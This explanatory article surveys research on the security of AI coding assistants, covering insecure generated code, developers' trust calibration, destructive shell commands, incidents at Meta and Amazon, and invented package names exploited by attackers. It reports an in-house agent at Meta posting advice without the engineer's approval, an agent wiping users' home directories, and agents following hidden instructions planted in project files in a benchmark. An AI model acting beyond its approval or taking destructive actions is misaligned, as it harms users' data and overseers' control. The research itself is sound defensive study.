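| Study | Model | What people without the assistant could use | Was security requested? | Measure |
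|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Codex, 2022 | Web | Tasks described as security-related | Secure or not, by task |
| Sandoval and colleagues | Smaller Codex model | Web | No request reported | Bugs per line and per function |
| Yardim and colleagues | Mostly ChatGPT, 2023–2024 | Web and AI | In two of four groups | Score from 0 to 7 |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Copilot with GPT-4o | Web | Yes | Known types of mistake |

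**Age of the model.** The two experiments with Codex reached different results, and the one with the weaker model found no measurable harm. Security problems persist with newer models. In *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development* (2026), Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues had 12 developers build a user-management system with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Prompting as they liked, the developers produced 162 confirmed weaknesses, 24 of them critical. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the developers would have done better alone. Paying for an assistant may not help much. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), a study of 159 freelancers, found no significant security benefit of the paid version of Google's Gemini over the free one.

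None of the four comparisons in the table used a model newer than GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, so they don't show whether developers using the strongest current models write safer code than developers without AI.

Perry, Sandoval and Mousavi all let people without the assistant search the web, so web access cannot explain why their results differ. It does affect what the results mean, because developers without AI copy code too. In Perry's folder task, those who got it right already knew the correct technique or found it online, and people with the assistant may have searched less. Official documentation led to safer code than Stack Overflow in Acar's experiment, so an assistant that replaces the documentation could make code less secure even if its suggestions are no worse than Stack Overflow's.

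**Whether anyone asked for security** explains most of the variation among Yardim's freelancers. It doesn't explain why Mousavi's developers all fell short, since they knew that security counted. But few of them told Copilot this, and Bappy and colleagues found that assistants do not apply security constraints by default. Kharma and colleagues had developers build a set of features, trained them to state security requirements in their prompts, and then had them build a comparable set. Weaknesses fell from 162 to 111 and critical ones from 24 to 5. Because the untrained round always came first, practice may account for part of the improvement.

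The kind of protection matters as well. In Kharma's study, mistakes about who may access what fell from 30 to 14, while weaknesses in handling sessions and browser requests stayed at 8. Password storage has a well-known solution that fits into one snippet, so a short request can be enough to get it. The Gmail task needed several protections, and a developer who has never heard of one is unlikely to ask for it.

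A strict standard for scoring code can hide differences between groups. Every solution in Mousavi's study failed, so the overall result could not favour either group, although the counts of individual mistakes were also close. In Sandoval's study, which group did better depends on whether the result is measured per line or per function, but neither measure shows a gap like the one Perry found.

People read the code in all four studies, so scanning tools don't explain the disagreement. Whether people or scanners check the code matters more when comparing these studies with tests of models alone. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a case in which an automated scanner found the expected weakness in 18% of Copilot's code samples, while people who read the samples found it in 74%.

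In *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, Egli and Balebako (2026) argue that many comparisons between people and models are unfair because the two sides received different tasks or instructions. They recommend giving both the same instructions and running the code in the same environment. They also recommend checking that the code works before judging its security, because a program that does nothing can be free of vulnerabilities.

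The tasks might explain the difference between Perry and Sandoval, which none of these four explanations does. Sandoval used only C, the one language in which Perry found no clear harm. On Perry's C task, the assistant kept answering in JavaScript or Go, and nobody copied its output directly. Harm appeared on the Python and JavaScript tasks, where the assistant could supply a short answer that worked but lacked a protection. Assistants may even improve security on harder tasks. According to Mousavi and colleagues, a 2024 study by Asare and colleagues with 25 participants found that Copilot improved security only on the more complex problem.

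On this reading, an assistant is most likely to do harm when its quickest working answer is insecure and the developer would otherwise have found a better one. This fits what happened with certificates on Stack Overflow, but the direct evidence is mainly Perry's experiment, which had 14 people in the group without the assistant and used a model that is now four years old.

### How often current models write insecure code

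The strongest models of October 2026 write safer code than their predecessors but still fail often. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports results on BaxBench, a test that attacks server programs written by models. The leading closed models produced code that both worked and withstood the attacks on 56–59% of first attempts, the best open-weight models (which anyone can download) on 40–52%, and weaker open models on 26–33%. On CWEval, which sets smaller tasks, the closed models scored 73–75%. On SusVibes, every leading model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points lower on security tests than on functional tests. Other figures from 2026 are worse, partly because they include older or smaller models. *Broken by Default* (2026) found vulnerabilities in 48% to 62% of the answers from seven such models. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) cites a report by Veracode, a company that sells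 security testing, in which code from more than 100 models failed 44% of security tests, almost the same share as in the first measurements. Veracode's prompts did not ask for secure code, so its figure is the closest to what a developer gets from a plain request. All of these tests concentrate on tasks where security matters, so the rates do not apply to everyday code.

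## How developers decide whether to check a suggestion

Checking every suggestion equally closely would use up much of the time an assistant saves, and checking none would let every mistake through. What matters is whether developers catch the suggestions that are wrong. Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on a source matches how reliable the source is. For any one suggestion there are four possible outcomes:

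| | Developer uses it | Developer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion is right | Time saved | Under-reliance |
| Suggestion is wrong | Over-reliance | Mistake avoided |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong suggestions that a developer uses, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right suggestions that a developer rejects. Someone who pastes everything has an over-reliance rate of 100% and an under-reliance rate of 0%. Repairing a flaw before using the code counts as rejecting the flawed part.

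Suppose an assistant gives Ana and Ben the same 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Each uses 75.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions used | 72 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Wrong suggestions used | 3 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Over-reliance | 15% | 75% |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 25% |

Ben uses three-quarters of the right suggestions and three-quarters of the wrong ones, so he would do just as well choosing at random. He lets through five times as many mistakes as Ana and also throws away more good code. Counting accepted suggestions would not reveal this difference, because both developers accept the same number. Ben's acceptance rate is also close to the assistant's accuracy of 80%, which makes his trust look about right on average.

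Both rates count all mistakes equally, although deleting the wrong folder does far more harm than misaligning a table on a web page. The percentages may understate how well developers do when they study destructive commands and skim everything else.

### What developers say about trust

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* had 30,903 responses, and 14,304 people answered a question about how much they trust the output of AI tools and agents at work.

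| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the answers that express some trust and reports a rise from 31% in 2025 to more than 87%. The comparison is misleading because the 2025 figures measured trust in the accuracy of AI output. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* put the share who trusted it that year at 33%, and The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) put the share who distrusted it at 46%. Someone who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks counts toward the 87%, but could easily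 have been among the 46% who distrusted it a year earlier.

Nearly half the respondents said their trust in AI depends on checking it, but the question didn't measure how often they check. The closest figure is in Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), where 16% reported visiting the site more often to look up the source of an AI answer. About 67% used AI to generate code in areas they knew, where they were better placed to judge it. Only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems, where a wrong command does the most damage.

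People who use AI more often also trust it more. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users in the 2025 survey trusted it, compared with 30% of weekly users. Daily users may have learned from experience that the tools are good, or people who trusted the tools from the start may use them more.

For *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues interviewed 27 software professionals between July 2023 and March 2024 and read 190 Reddit posts and comments. Most interviewees mistrusted AI on security, but almost all used it to generate code, and many also used it for security work such as looking for vulnerabilities.

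Almost all of the developers said they read the generated code first. Many then copied it, ran it to see whether it worked, and fixed it if it did not. About half also had a colleague review it. Most checked whether the code worked rather than whether it was safe, and one said he did not check security at all. Running a shell command to test it is not a safeguard, because a harmful command does its damage when it runs.

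Some interviewees did not think short snippets needed much scrutiny. One said of the few lines he usually generated, "Those are small functions; they don't have security concerns at all," though the `find` command in the first section is only one line. Another interviewee said he could ask ChatGPT for code in Rust, a language he barely knew, but couldn't tell whether the result was correct.

Klemmer and colleagues warn that their interviewees may have exaggerated how much they check suggestions. The researchers also recruited only people who dealt with security at least sometimes, and these interviewees reported far more confidence in their secure-coding skills than developers in earlier samples. Ordinary developers probably check less than the interviewees said they did.

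The interviewees mistrusted assistants mainly because the code had failed to work. Few had run into an actual security problem with one. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in a survey of 238 people. About nine in ten were students, though most had been paid to program. Of 140 who explained why they distrusted tools that generate code, 112 said the code was wrong or did not fit their needs. Only three people in the whole survey gave security as a reason. Insecure code that works gives developers no reason to trust the assistant less.

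Many of the people in the survey also could not have found a security flaw by looking, though about 82% said they had some experience with computer security. When Oh and colleagues quizzed them on two short pieces of vulnerable code, 41% found the flaw in one, 18% found it in the other, and only 8% found both. Those who claimed security experience trusted AI-generated code more than the rest did, but trust did not differ significantly between people who scored well on the quiz and those who scored badly.

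### What developers did with insecure suggestions

Oh and colleagues also ran a laboratory study with 30 professional developers from three companies, who averaged ten years of programming experience. Ten had a code generation tool, which returns a whole snippet from a written request, much as a chat assistant does. Another ten had a code completion tool, which suggests the next piece of code as the developer types. The remaining ten had neither, and everyone could search the web. The researchers had set up both tools to give insecure suggestions and did not tell the developers.

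The developers had to encrypt social security numbers, fetch records from a database, and look up a website's network address by running a system command from Python. These tasks left room for four flaws:

| Flaw | Took it from the generation tool | Took it from the completion tool | Had it without any tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key written into the code | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode (ECB) | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
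| Database query open to injected commands | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| System command open to injected commands | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Across all four flaws, developers took the insecure suggestion in 33 of 40 cases (83%) with the generation tool and in 13 of 40 (33%) with the completion tool. Yet in the survey, 12% said they trusted generation tools often or always, compared with about 51% for completion tools. These results show that low stated trust in a type of tool does not guarantee that developers will reject its mistakes. The survey and the laboratory study had different participants, so the results do not prove that any developer acted against their own stated views.

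Some developers never saw the bad suggestion, so the 33% is not a true rate of over-reliance. Most of the completion group began by searching the web, and five pasted code they found there. The tool offered nothing when a developer pasted a complete snippet. Most of the generation group asked the tool first and started from its answer. The gap therefore reflects where the first draft came from at least as much as how carefully developers judged it. One developer, who wrote her own system command without consulting the generation tool, said that starting with the tool would have made its code seem "the only way to go".

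Accepting a bad suggestion also did the most harm on tasks where developers would otherwise have found something safer, as in Perry's experiment. Nine of the ten developers without a tool wrote the same kind of database flaw, so the generation tool made little difference there. On the other tasks, developers without a tool often did better. The official documentation recommended a secure encryption mode, and Python runs system commands in the safer way by default.

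Most of the generation group skimmed the code for its logic, ran it and submitted it if the output looked right. Four said they weren't confident they understood it. On the system command task, all ten rated the work "very easy", although confidence in understanding the code was low in every group. Even one of the more cautious developers, who rejected the tool's code on two tasks, worried mainly about whether the code would run. He said he would have been happy to use it if he had known that such tools worked.

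Security specialists did not clearly do better, though with only four in each group, the study was too small to settle whether expertise helps. All eight specialists with a tool ended up with an insecure encryption key. When the researchers asked them afterwards, most knew about the dangers but said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available. One tried to generate a random key, ran into errors, and went back to the tool's fixed one. Perry's participants with security experience copied less than the others, so expertise may still help when people have time to use it.

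The study dates from 2023, and nothing real depended on the code. The results also don't measure under-reliance, because the tools were set up to be wrong on these points, so a developer who rejected every suggestion would have looked perfectly calibrated.

### When security waits for the review

A developer who writes a program by hand has to decide, while writing, how to handle each input. With an assistant, that decision may come up only when somebody reviews the finished code. Bappy and colleagues conclude from their interviews that AI shifts security thinking from writing code to reviewing it, when developers have to weigh it against deadlines.

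The engineers were in three groups, based on whether they had entered the profession before 2022, in 2022–2023, or from 2024 onwards. The sessions ran from November 2025 to January 2026, and the 14 engineers who did the coding task used Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of them asked for security in their first request, though one passage of the paper gives the number who didn't ask as 12 of the 14. Some had named the relevant dangers in the interview just before, and talking about security first, if it had any effect, should have made them more likely to ask.

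Of the two engineers who caught unstated problems, one noticed the missing access check while reading the code. The other finished the task and then asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, which takes a few seconds and which nobody else did. The answer included a way to overload the server that he hadn't thought of.

These two came from different groups, and the people who missed problems were spread across all three, so having started work before AI tools became common made no visible difference. But two successes are too few to compare groups. Even the most experienced engineer had only five years in the job, so we can't tell how people with 15 or 20 years of experience would do.

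Most engineers in Bappy and colleagues' study rated their trust in AI between 4 and 7 out of 10. They trusted it about equally for routine and security-critical code, although mistakes in security-critical code matter much more. Engineers who compared the AI to a junior colleague were more likely to describe careful reviewing, but they did not consistently ask for security in the task. Stated distrust generally seems to be a poor guide to behaviour. Most of Yardim's students also said they distrusted AI on security, and most did not check every snippet. Perry's participants who had an assistant were overconfident about insecure answers.

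### Why people follow bad advice

Pasted commands often change settings rather than add code to a program. The closest experiment is in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025), where 15 Windows users, none of them security professionals, set up a work laptop with a chatbot's help. The five tasks covered passwords, antivirus software, the firewall, disk encryption and the screen lock, in varying order. The researchers configured the chatbot to give sound advice on the first three tasks and bad advice on the last two, and didn't tell participants about the switch.

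Participants followed the bad advice in 16 of 30 tasks. (According to the paper's introduction, eight people followed all of it and four followed some, which would make 20.) Participants expressed distrust in 17 of the 28 trust ratings for these tasks, so several people must have followed advice they did not trust. One participant opened two firewall ports that should have stayed closed and explained, "I followed the instructions given by the chatbot". He said he had "little confidence in their correctness", but he had never configured a firewall and didn't know what else to do.

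Unfamiliar subjects made people easier to mislead. Participants knew least about firewalls and antivirus software, and they distrusted the bad advice least on those tasks. Five of the six who received bad advice about the screen lock distrusted it, because anyone can see the risk of leaving a work computer unlocked, even without technical knowledge.

A plausible reason also made bad advice more convincing. Security experts advise against running two antivirus programs at once, but the chatbot recommended it so that one could catch what the other missed. One participant called this "a smart move". The chatbot also justified passwords of three or four letters by saying that modern practice no longer required long ones. People who are used to different password rules on every website may have taken this for another rule.

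Some participants trusted the chatbot's advice about a setting more when it correctly described where to find that setting. One person's rating rose from 2 to 3 out of 5 after the chatbot advised turning off the screen lock, apparently because it gave correct directions to the menu. Another participant tried to follow correct firewall directions in the wrong program, found that nothing matched, and stopped trusting the chatbot completely.

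Developers who test a snippet by running it make much the same inference as people who trust a chatbot's advice to change a Windows setting because its directions led to the right menu. The directions can be correct even if changing the setting is a bad idea. Likewise, a `find` command that runs without an error has valid syntax, but deleting the files may still be a mistake.

Participants probably followed more of the bad advice than they would have in ordinary life. They could not search the web, and the written tasks told them to act on the chatbot's advice. One said, "I trust it because I was told to use it". They had also had time to build trust over three earlier tasks with a good chatbot. The reasons they gave are more useful than the share of bad advice they followed, though developers would be more familiar with some of the subjects.

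### Which cues change behaviour

If people judge a suggestion by whether it runs or sounds plausible, an assistant could give them better cues. Much of the experimental work on such cues comes from outside programming.

According to Bappy and colleagues, a 2024 experiment by Lee and colleagues found that showing people several answers from a language model, some of them inconsistent with each other, reduced over-reliance and improved understanding. A developer shown two `find` commands with `-delete` in different places would at least wonder why they differ. But this only works if the answers disagree. One engineer in Bappy's study complained that AI tools kept offering the same solution however she worded the request. Several answers with the same flaw could make a flawed solution look safer than it is.

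Explanations also change behaviour, though not always for the better. Lit and colleagues cite a study by Feng and Boyd-Graber in which players in a team quiz accepted or rejected an AI partner's answers based on the evidence and reasoning it gave. In the laptop experiment, by contrast, the false reason for installing two antivirus programs helped persuade people. An explanation improves calibration only if wrong suggestions come with reasons that the reader can recognise as worse. A developer who knows what the log files are for could spot a problem from the sentence "this deletes every log older than 30 days", whereas "this is the standard way to free disk space" would only make the command sound safer.

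Not getting a good reason for a suggestion sometimes changed people's opinion of it but not what they did. One participant in the laptop study asked the chatbot to justify its password advice and wasn't convinced by the answer. He wrote that he didn't know whether he could trust it, then made a password from the names of someone he knew and that person's pet.

**Stated accuracy** affects trust, but much less once people have seen how a model performs. Yin and colleagues found this in an experiment, also described by Lit and colleagues, in which people saw a model's predictions about speed dating and a figure for its accuracy. An overall figure also doesn't show which suggestions are wrong. A developer told that the assistant is right 80% of the time could accept about 80% of its suggestions and still be as bad as Ben at choosing which ones to accept.

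Showing a confidence level for each suggestion could direct developers' attention to the doubtful ones. Some of Klemmer's interviewees asked for this, complaining that assistants sound equally sure whether they are right or wrong. One of Bappy's engineers said of her tool that "sometimes it says garbage very confidently". These comments do not show that developers would check more if they had confidence levels. The levels would also have to be accurate, since a high one on an insecure snippet would encourage people to paste it.

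Developers care even more about sources. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 93% of those who answered said cited sources were at least somewhat important for trusting an AI answer, and 52% called them very important. Lit and colleagues recommend that company chatbots cite sources by default so that employees can check the advice, but their experiment did not test this. A link helps only if the developer opens it and the page is sound. In Chen's study of Stack Overflow, nearly half the accepted security answers examined were insecure, so a link to one of them could make a bad suggestion more convincing.

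## Commands that take effect as soon as they are run

Pasted code usually sits in a file for a while, where tests, code review and version control can catch or undo a mistake, but developers often try a pasted command for the first time on the system it is meant to change.

The shell also runs a pasted block line by line, and by default it continues after a line fails. Suppose an assistant suggests `cd /srv/shop/cache` followed by `rm -rf *`. The first line moves to the cache folder, and the second deletes nearly everything in whatever folder the terminal is in. If the cache folder doesn't exist on this server, the first line fails and the second runs in the folder the developer was already in.

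In *BashCoder-R1*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write commands for Bash, a widely used Linux shell. They consider a script that mishandles a filename containing a space more dangerous than one that fails outright, because the first can complete part of its work and leave the system in an inconsistent state before anyone notices.

Many commands are harmless, such as `df -h`, which only shows how full the disks are. Commands also differ less from code when a team saves them in a script and reviews it like any other file.

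Some bad commands also contain detectable errors. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested an automatic check that inspects a command before it runs. The check caught 95.8% of 7,944 commands deliberately broken with missing programs, faulty syntax or nonexistent options, and wrongly flagged 10% of valid commands. But it would pass a `find` command with a misplaced `-delete`, because the command is valid. Althoubi uses the term "silent failure" for an action that takes effect in the wrong place without an error.

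### How a plausible command goes wrong

A valid command can still do damage because of something the developer never typed into the chat.

| What goes wrong | What the command does | What the assistant could not know |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Deletes everything in the folder whose name is stored in `BUILD_DIR` | Nobody has set `BUILD_DIR` in this terminal |
| Wrong machine | Empties the database and loads sample data | The terminal window belongs to the live shop, not the test copy |
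| Outdated information | Wipes the spare server, `db2` | The team made `db2` its main database last month |
| More privilege than needed | Gives every account full access to a folder, to get past "Permission denied" | The folder also holds the password to the customer database |
| No way back | Returns the project to its last saved version | The developer has not saved today's work in version control |

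In the first example, the command might be `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`. If the variable is empty, the command becomes `rm -rf /*` and starts deleting from the top of the file system. Agents make similar mistakes. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wiped users' home directories in "a handful" of cases while trying to change a variable for a temporary folder. These users had given the agent full access without a sandbox.

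Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) show in *SABER* that the same command, such as one that resets a database, can be routine on a development machine and catastrophic on a live one. They also mention `chmod -R 777`, which lets every account on a computer read, change and run everything in a folder. A model may suggest it to fix a permission error. The error then disappears, and the developer has no obvious reason to look further.

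Developers rely on version control to undo mistakes, but some of its commands delete work that was never saved in its history and so can't be restored from it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that requests as simple as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead to destructive commands. One of these, `git reset --hard`, discards edits that the developer hasn't yet saved in version control. Another, `git clean -xfd`, deletes files that version control doesn't track, which often include local settings and passwords that the team deliberately kept out of it.

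In *NaSh*, Gyawali and Kallas (2025) argue that a shell that accepts plain-language requests should help users recover from errors, because such requests are ambiguous and models can do unintended things even when a request is clear. An ordinary terminal doesn't offer this help. Install commands and commands planted by an attacker add a further danger because they bring in someone else's software.

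### Wrong advice at Meta

In March 2026, an employee at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum. According to The Information, which cited internal messages and an incident report, a software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse the question. The agent then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) adds that the answer was meant only for the engineer.

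An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours Meta staff could open sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see. (ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives the time as over two hours.) Meta classed the incident as SEV1, its second-highest severity level, and has since fixed the problem.

Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled". According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, the company also said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. Clayton said that the agent had only given an answer, and that a human could have given the same bad advice. The Verge replied that a human might have tested the advice more thoroughly before sharing it.

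Clayton's comparison is fair, as the research on Stack Overflow shows, but it doesn't make the incident less worrying. If wrong advice from any source could open up the data, the weak point was an employee acting on that advice. The agent did not need access to the data. Nik Kairinos, head of the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that it "just needed a human to trust its output". A permission prompt before posting might have kept the answer off the forum, although the engineer could still have read it and passed it on.

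Labelling the answer did not prevent the incident either. Clayton said that the answer carried a disclaimer identifying it as a bot's, and that the employee's reply in the thread showed they knew this. In Clayton's view, the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had "known better, or did other checks". But if that engineer was also the person who asked the question, as ITPro's account suggests, they probably asked because they didn't know the answer, so they were unlikely to spot the mistake.

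None of these accounts includes the text of the advice. The employee may have pasted a command, changed a setting by hand or edited some code, and may have altered the suggestion first. It is also unclear what the employee checked or whether a colleague approved the change. The incident is good evidence that an AI system can cause harm through a person who has more access than it does, but it isn't a confirmed case of someone using an AI suggestion unchanged.

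### An outdated wiki at Amazon

The same month, news outlets linked a series of outages at Amazon's online shop to AI. Roytburg (2026) summarises the reporting for Fortune in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. According to the Financial Times, the shop had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. An internal document for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter, but somebody deleted the phrase before the meeting.

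CNBC obtained a note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of infrastructure for Amazon's online shop. He wrote that "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI were not yet fully in place, and announced "controlled friction" for changes to the shop's most critical parts. eWeek's *Amazon’s AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website* reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes.

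Amazon disputed much of this in a public statement. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that incident, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon said it had dealt with the problem and updated its internal guidance. It denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI, and said the Financial Times had corrected some of its original claims.

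Both accounts have limits. The reporters saw internal documents that Amazon has not published, while Amazon knows what happened but has an interest in playing down AI's role. The accounts may also conflict less than they seem to, since "controlled friction" could mean a slower release process, which would not contradict Amazon's denial of new approval rules.

Amazon also said that the cause of the AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. The wiki was out of date before any AI tool read it, so an engineer who went straight to the page could have made the same mistake. But someone reading the page might notice an old date or the name of a system that no longer exists, and a confidently worded summary can leave out both. It is not publicly known whether the engineer saw where the advice came from.

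Meta's spokesperson said the engineer should have known better or checked more, while Amazon also blamed systems that failed to contain a mistake. Amazon's approach seems more useful, because limiting how much one change can affect works even when both the person and the AI tool are wrong.

Amazon has not said what the engineer did, whether it involved a command, or whether this incident was the six-hour outage, although Fortune's headline links the advice to the site's crashes. Both incidents became public after reporters obtained internal documents. Similar mistakes at smaller companies would probably never make the news, so these two cases can't be used to estimate how common such mistakes are.

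### How often models get commands wrong

In *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025) gave models 300 requests in plain English and compared what each resulting command did with what a correct one did. The best model, GPT-4o, got 74% right. The true figure may be higher, because the automatic comparison failed to recognise 17% of matching commands in an earlier trial.

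A wrong command can look nearly right, and a developer who reads only the first half of the line may approve it. When the researchers asked a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to remove all empty folders from a directory, it produced a suitable `find` command but then added `rm -f /dev/null`, which they had not requested. `/dev/null` is a special file that programs use to discard unwanted output, and deleting it corrupted the test system.

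More recent models make far fewer mistakes. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested models on 56 tasks, most involving text that is easy to garble, such as filenames with quotation marks. Each model had one attempt. When the commands ran directly, the six strongest setups got 91% to 100% right.

When the researchers sent the same commands through a second shell, the success rate fell by 55 to 73 percentage points, and by 29 to 57 points even on the simplest tasks. Developers use a second shell when they put a command in quotation marks after `ssh`, a program for working on remote computers. The first shell processes the text before sending it on, so it may replace `$HOME` with the name of a local folder or treat a quotation mark inside the command as the end of it.

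Telling the models about the second shell brought GPT-5.6 back to 91%, but the smaller Qwen3.5-27B stayed at 30%. The adapted commands often failed when run directly. A correct command can therefore fail when a developer runs it unchanged in a different environment from the one the model assumed. Moving commands between Linux and macOS mattered less. Success rates differed by at most 3.6 points for six of the eight setups, and by 7 to 12.5 points for the other two.

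The absence of an error was a poor sign that a command had worked. In Li and colleagues' tests, between 23% and 47% of the failed runs returned a success code. ShellCheck, a popular tool that checks shell commands for mistakes, flagged only about a third of the commands that failed solely because of the second shell.

Yu and colleagues report higher scores, but their tests seem lenient. The tests checked whether commands worked on 773 single-line tasks. Several models had identical pass rates of 93% because 54 tasks failed whatever the model wrote. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, also scored 93%, yet it scored only 17% to 49% in Westenfelder's study, depending on the method. An even smaller model passed the tests on 90% of tasks, although only 84% of its commands had valid syntax.

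Yu and colleagues also ran ShellCheck on the commands. About 32% of the commands written by DeepSeek-V3.2, the best of the existing models on these tasks, had invalid syntax or triggered a warning. Some warnings concern style, so this isn't a rate of dangerous commands. The result does show that a command that works in a test could still fail when a filename or folder differs from what the model expected.

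### Whether models point out the danger unasked

Unlike those tests, one by Hu and colleagues measured whether a model notices that a correct command would do harm. They had 13 models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, work as agents on 716 tasks in sandboxed project folders. In some tasks, an attacker had hidden instructions in the project's files. In others, the request was reasonable but the model could choose between a safe method and a risky one, such as deleting far more than necessary. In the rest, a file in the project showed that carrying out the request would be unsafe, and the model was supposed to find that warning, tell the user and suggest something safer.

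Even the best model caused or recommended something harmful in more than 54% of cases, and the highest rate of safe completion was 31%. These figures combine all three kinds of task, and every task contained a trap, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary requests go wrong. They are evidence that missing information isn't the whole problem, because these agents could inspect the project and still often went ahead.

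Refusing harmful requests turned out to be a different skill from avoiding unsafe actions. On HarmBench, a test that openly asks models for harmful help, GPT-5.4 never complied and Opus 4.6 complied 0.6% of the time. A request to free disk space isn't harmful, so it gives a model no reason to refuse. Daniel Vaughan's *SABER* (2026), a blog post about Hu and colleagues' results, notes that models rarely gave a justified refusal before an unsafe action.

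*RiOSWorld* (2025), a test of agents that operate a computer, looks more directly at warnings. Its judge model marks an answer as unsafe if the agent goes ahead with a risky system command without showing that it understands the danger. A warning, a detailed request for confirmation and a refusal all count as showing this. But for someone who will run the command themselves, a warning leaves them with the command and a reason to be careful, while a refusal may send them to another source that has no warning.

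Newer models may take fewer destructive actions. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. But a model that has learned not to run a destructive command may still write one in a chat, where the person decides whether to run it.

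There seems to be no published figure for how often chat assistants warn about a risky command when the user hasn't asked about safety. Results for agents are only a rough guide, because chat assistants have less information about the user's computer but usually explain their answers. Researchers could test this directly by asking current assistants ordinary questions, such as how to free space on a full disk, and counting how many answers mention that the deletion is permanent.

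## Invented packages and planted commands

Attackers can exploit developers who paste AI suggestions unchanged, though nobody had set out to deceive the engineers at Meta and Amazon. An attacker can register a software package under a name that models tend to invent, or plant a harmful command where people look for help.

### Why an invented name is dangerous

A package is code that someone has published for others to use. Developers can install one with a single command from a registry, which is a public collection of packages. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 npm, the main registry for JavaScript, held about 4.2 million package names and PyPI, the main one for Python, held 857,000. Anyone with an email address can publish a package, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload.

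Installing a package can run its author's code before the developer has used the package. Durnas explains in *What is Slopsquatting?* that malicious packages generally run a script after installation that collects any access keys it can find and sends them to the attacker. Some contain no harmful code but fetch it from another server during installation, so a simple scan of the package finds nothing.

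An invented package is one that a model names but that doesn't exist. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, look up every package it names and register the missing ones. When the model later gives someone else the same name, that person installs the attacker's package. The Register's *AI code suggestions sabotage software supply chain* (2025) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with the term "slopsquatting" for this trick. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the model, whereas Oh and colleagues had to set up their tools to give insecure code.

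Developers often encounter an invented package name while fixing an error. Park's *Slopsquatting* describes a 2025 test in which OpenAI's Deep Research wrote a small web application that crashed. The agent recommended installing a missing package, but the installation failed because PyPI had no package of that name. If an attacker had registered the name, the installation would have succeeded and looked like any other.

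The "not found" error therefore protects developers only until somebody registers the name. After that, looking up the package doesn't help much, because it has a page in the registry. Feross Aboukhadijeh, who runs the security company Socket, told The Register that such packages sometimes come with realistic descriptions and fake code repositories.

The `npx` command, which downloads and runs a JavaScript tool in one step, prompts the user for confirmation before installing anything. But Eriksen points out in *npx Confusion* that the prompt doesn't show whether the package is malware or a real tool.

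Registries block some new names. npm, for example, rejects those that are too similar to existing ones. Churilov found 104 names that five different models had all invented, and 54 of them were one character away from the name of a real package. Durnas argues that npm's rule doesn't stop slopsquatting because invented names resemble nothing in the registry, but this is only partly right given Churilov's finding. PyPI's security team reviewed an earlier version of Churilov's list, which had more than 100 Python names, and said its rules left 41 of them open to registration.

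### How often models invent packages

The standard measurement comes from *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), which tested 16 models on writing Python and JavaScript code. About half the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions, and the rest were tasks a model wrote from the descriptions of widely used packages.

The researchers collected package names from any install commands in the answers. They also asked each model twice which packages were needed, once showing it the code and once repeating the original task. They then compared every name with lists of all the packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

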